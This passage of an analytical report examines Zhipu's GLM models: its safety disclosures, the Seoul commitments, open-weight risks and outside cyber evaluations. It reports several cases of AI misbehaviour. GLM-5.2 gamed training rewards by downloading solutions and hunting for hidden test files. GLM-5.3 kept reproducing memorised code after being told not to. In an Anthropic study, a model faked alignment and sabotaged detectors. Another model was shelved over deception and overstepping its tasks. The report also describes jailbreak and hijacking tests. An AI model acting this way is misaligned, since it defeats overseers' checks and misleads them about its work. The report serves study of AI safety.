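The paper includes no safety tests but discusses misuse. Hou and colleagues write that the method could "make it easier to optimize models for harmful objectives", and they call for responsible release and monitoring of any system built with it. This discussion goes further than T1's template sentence. The advice also applies to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released the month before without publishing any results on its safeguards.

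Hou and colleagues also warn that training a model on real users' changing tastes would need stronger safeguards, monitoring and a privacy review. In their experiment, the model received a reward of 1 only if GLM-4.7, acting as judge, approved both the quality and the style of its writing. When the researchers switched the favoured style from cute to melodramatic to classical, the model quickly followed. OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with training on users' thumbs-up clicks supports this warning.

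### How GLM-5.2 cheated

A verifiable reward depends only on the result, not on how the model got there. This matters little for a maths problem, since the model can only write text. A coding agent can run commands, search the disk and often reach the internet, which gives it many more ways to pass a test.

GLM-5.2 found several ways to cheat during training. According to The Decoder's account of Zhipu's launch post, the model downloaded solutions from GitHub, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and chained commands together to find secret test cases and feed them into its own script. It did this more often than its predecessor, which *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter report on the model, identifies as GLM-5.1. The report adds that Zhipu had moved from GRPO to PPO because the tasks had become so long.

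Zhipu responded with a two-stage "anti-hacking" module. A rule-based filter first flags suspicious actions, such as a download from a code repository, and a language model then judges them. The second stage makes sense because the same command can download a library, which is normal programming work, or the finished answer, which is cheating.

Zhipu seems to have applied this lesson to its next model, GLM-5.3. Verdent, a software vendor, reports that Zhipu wrote the checking programs without looking at the reference solution, used the model's own attempts to expose shortcuts, and checked that doing nothing didn't earn the reward. These measures fix the tasks before training, whereas the GLM-5.2 module guards against shortcuts during training.

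These papers describe reward hacking as a training fault that inflates the reward and spoils the data. It is one, and a company with no interest in safety would still want to fix it. But when a model searches for files it was not meant to see, it is also showing a small-scale version of the behavior people worry about in capable agents. For safety, it would be useful to know whether this behavior persists after training and whether it appears in other tasks.

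MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the second question in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about possible cheats and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own pipeline. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. The researchers had deliberately primed the model, so GLM-5.2 may not have developed the same behavior. Still, the result is a reason to include a count of cheating attempts in a safety evaluation as well as an engineering post.

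The Decoder calls Zhipu's disclosure "unusually candid". Zhipu gave specifics and admitted that its newer model cheated more, but Western labs were already publishing such disclosures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's risks and behaviour released with it in May 2025, had a section on reward hacking. It reported that the model wrote code tailored to the tests about two-thirds less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. The card also covered tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it presented reward hacking as one safety problem among others.

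### Missing work or missing pages?

Capability may have displaced safety, and what these papers report points that way. In 2024 the GLM team described a red team and gave a safety score. In 2025 it gave safety scores and listed safety among the things for annotators to weigh. The 2026 report leaves safety out of its three aims for general training. Meanwhile, agent training, at first covered in a short section, came to involve thousands of environments and a new algorithm.

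The work on reasoning displaced little safety work because there was little to begin with. The 2024 safety score came from a multiple-choice test, and the April 2024 paper on ChatGLM's preference training included no safety scores. The new reasoning methods also solved problems, such as collapsing training runs and idle chips, that the team would have faced whatever it did about safety.

The other reading is that technical reports are a poor guide to how much safety training a model has received. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek. Its first paper on the R1 reasoning model, in January 2025, mentioned a reward for harmlessness but gave no scores on safety tests. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* that September, described a safety reward model trained on 106,000 requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It also compared R1's safety with that of other models and rated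 it moderate, about level with GPT-4o. DeepSeek warned that users could trick R1 into giving plans for explosives, and that further training of a public model could remove its protections.

GLM-5.2, whose refusals of hacking requests are unexplained, may be a similar case. Comparing a GLM technical report with an Anthropic system card is also unfair in one respect, because the documents serve different purposes. Anthropic's papers on training algorithms don't usually include weapons tests either.

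This defence is more convincing for refusals than for severe risks. A lab can train a model to refuse with a few thousand examples and not think them worth describing. Testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack takes specialists, specially designed tasks and a decision about how to act on the results. A lab that had done such testing would have good reasons to publish at least a summary, especially if it had promised governments that it would. The training papers can't show whether Zhipu did this testing, but they do show which problems it published solutions to. When GLM-5.2's cheating threatened the quality of its training, for example, the company built a detector and publicly explained how it worked.

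## Open weights and the Seoul safety commitments

In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

### What the signatories promised

The commitments are voluntary. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models before deploying them. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company agreed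 to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

One such threshold might be the point at which a model lets an amateur break into a well-defended network. The company would then need a test for that ability, a score that counts as reaching the threshold, and safeguards that still work when someone tries to get round them. If the company published these, outsiders could check whether it had kept its commitment.

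The Seoul commitments don't forbid open weights, and the companies that signed them agreed to secure only weights they have not released. But the companies also agreed to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work. For a downloadable model, foreseeable misuse surely includes someone removing the safeguards.

Zhipu would have a weak argument that the promise never applied to it. The text covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and GLM models have usually trailed the best American ones by several months, but Cohere and Naver don't lead the field either and both published frameworks. The text also allows companies to withhold sensitive details from the public and share them with their home governments, so Chinese officials may know more about Zhipu's testing than outsiders do. But a company can still publish a framework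 without those details.

### Who published a framework

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks these documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists ten of the first 16 signatories as having published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories without one included China's Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, but also France's Mistral and the American company Inflection AI.

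The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found that Zhipu had no published framework. None has been found since, and the download page for GLM-5.3, the flagship model Zhipu released in August, doesn't mention one. As of December 2026, Zhipu appears to be 22 months late in publishing one.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, Zhipu said it had an internal plan to keep human-level AI controllable but preferred not to publish it because its models had not reached that level. This is the closest thing to an explanation for the missing framework, but it is inadequate because companies are meant to set the Seoul thresholds before a model reaches them.

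The institute's 2026 index asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies, from A to F:

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| Zhipu | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D |
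| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Zhipu did better than Meta on current harms, a category that includes privacy and military use as well as standard tests of harmful answers. It failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. These results are roughly what one would expect from a company whose regulator sets pass marks for content safety but not for severe risks. The reviewers likewise attributed Zhipu's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to its own leadership, although they found the company more transparent than its Chinese peers.

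A published safety framework doesn't guarantee much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found many commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. It calculates that a company adopting every best practice of its peers would score 54%, compared with a median of about 18%. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their limits. Reviewers could detect these changes because the earlier pledges were public, but they have no such record for Zhipu.

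### The Chinese industry commitments

Zhipu signed a second set of safety commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, 01.AI and MiniMax. They agreed to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' risks and limits, and study the safety of new uses such as agents.

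Unlike the Seoul text, the document mentions open models directly. Signatories must "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and define "realistic safety risk baselines". But they don't have to publish those baselines or stop if a model crosses one, so a company could keep all six commitments and still break the main promise it made in Seoul. For large models, the document emphasizes reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and it mentions neither weapons nor cyberattacks.

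### Tang's case for openness

In a staff memo that Bloomberg reviewed, Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, wrote that the most advanced AI should stay broadly accessible, and that security comes from participation, sharing and oversight instead of technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that Zhipu has a commercial interest in this view, because its models spread worldwide by being free. Reuters had just reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models, so Tang wasn't simply following the government.

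Tang takes safety research seriously enough to raise it with staff. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) describes a staff letter in which Tang names "extreme safety governance" as one of four technical priorities. The letter, which sets out plans rather than results, also singles out mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reaches its decisions.

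Some good evidence supports openness. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Openness also made outside oversight easier, because the US testing body CAISI was able to download GLM-5.2's weights and examine the model on its own servers.

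The main objection to releasing weights is that a developer can't recall, patch or switch off a model once people have downloaded it. Anyone with the weights and a modest budget can also remove its trained refusals. This weakens the comparison with open-source software, where many people look for flaws and the developers issue fixes that most users want. An attacker whose copy of a model will help with anything has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

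How much this matters depends on what attackers could get elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A writer in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should strengthen their defences instead. That may be right in the long run, but defenders can use the months before open models catch up to find and repair flaws, and they have less time to do so each time an open release narrows the gap.

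Western companies disagree about this too, so Tang's position is not distinctively Chinese. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) places Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

### What the US government found in GLM-5.2

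In the absence of results from Zhipu itself, CAISI's report of July 2026 offers the most detailed evidence on GLM-5.2's safeguards.

The model still refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who copied one from the internet would have gained little.

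GLM-5.2 was next given ten exploit-development tasks, each of which required it to build an attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It refused none of them, probably because the tasks didn't state a malicious purpose. Security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused couldn't help them. But an attacker can also leave out the purpose, so safeguards that respond mainly to stated intentions will stop only careless attackers.

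GLM-5.2 was also less capable at this work than the best American models. In a separate capability test on all 41 flaws, it earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI measured how willing the model was to answer, not whether its answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

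GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. Hijacking threatens the person using the agent, so a company selling agents has more commercial reason to prevent it than to prevent customers from misusing agents against others.

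The comparison with American models is not like for like, because CAISI tested those models with their developers' extra filters and tested GLM-5.2 without any, as someone running a downloaded copy would use it. Zhipu's own online service might have blocked more. But CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so its results understate what a determined user could get from the weights.

### The release of GLM-5.3

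Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training, but GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym within two hours, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Zhipu writes on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

The page calls this capability "emergent", suggesting a side effect, but Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Perhaps the company wanted an improvement and got a bigger one than it had planned. Surprises like this are a good reason to set thresholds in advance. Otherwise, a company has to decide what is tolerable when the model already exists and customers are waiting for it.

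Zhipu held the weights back for two weeks, until 28 August, to test and strengthen its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings. In its launch post, quoted in a WIRED story reposted by traeai, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks". A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

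The safeguards had three layers. Zhipu's online service screened requests for abuse, a second check examined the purpose of a task while the model was working on it, and training taught the model itself to refuse. Zhipu was unusually frank for a product launch about the limits of these safeguards. It said that only the trained refusals would still work once the weights were public, as Securities Times' *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* recounts, and admitted that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after that.

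Zhipu was less open about what would have stopped the release. It announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests, and the download page lists scores for hacking ability but none for safeguards. Zhipu might have extended the delay if the tests had gone badly, but under a Seoul-style framework the release would have depended on a published threshold instead of a date.

It is also hard to attribute the delay to the Seoul commitments. Zhipu had signed them more than two years earlier, yet it released GLM-5.2 in June without a comparable pause. By August, Anthropic had already restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and the US and Chinese governments were both considering new controls on open models. Any of these could have influenced Zhipu, as could its own alarm at the test results.

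*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights were released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them with almost no conditions. But the article may be wrong about the licence, because it also gives the model 320 billion parameters, while the download page lists 753 billion. Anyone planning to build on GLM-5.3 should therefore check the licence file. A stricter licence would restrain companies that worry about lawsuits but do little to stop criminals.

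### The September assessments

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks, but about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In 410 attempts at building a complete attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Claude Mythos Preview 56 times. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so this result fits CAISI's estimate of the gap fairly well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues also report that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude models with theirs switched on. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3's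 abilities could also help defenders.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Zhipu's free ones, so a report that the free model is dangerous serves its business and supports its policy of restricting access. Independent tests provide some confirmation. In October the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. In July, CAISI had reported the same lack of refusals on exploit tasks for GLM-5.2. The tests differ, but Zhipu's extra safety work doesn't seem to have made the newer model refuse such tasks.

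Irregular's results also suggest that the cheating Zhipu found during GLM-5.2's training can persist in finished models. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to. Zhipu's improvements to its training tasks had evidently not removed this behavior.

Zhipu does not appear to have answered either report in public. The day after Anthropic's report, Securities Times reported its findings alongside Zhipu's August description of the safeguards but included no new response from the company. AsiaOne reported that Zhipu did not immediately reply to a request for comment on Irregular's findings. Zhipu had said in mid-September that 100 security companies and other organisations were using GLM models and that cybersecurity was the first specialised market to bring GLM-5.3 revenue at scale. Stricter refusals could drive away some of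 those customers, so the business case for a permissive model is strong.

### How Western labs held models back

Anthropic had faced a similar decision that spring. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release. Instead, Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had about two months before a related model with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, went on general sale, compared with the two weeks Zhipu's partners had before the weights became public. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview as a free download.

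Restricting models has drawbacks, as Hugging Face found when American models refused to help with its investigation. Companies also did not always choose the restrictions themselves. Within days of Fable 5's release in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Any comparison of Zhipu with Anthropic therefore has to consider their governments too.

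In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI was worried about what the model might do on its own, whereas Zhipu and Anthropic were worried about what people might do with theirs. Zhipu has not publicly described holding back a GLM model for misbehaviour of this kind, although its engineers had caught GLM-5.2 searching for hidden test files.

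A company that runs its model only on its own servers can also correct a mistake after release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. Zhipu can update its online service too, but not the copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines. The model's download page shows more than 410,000 downloads in one month.
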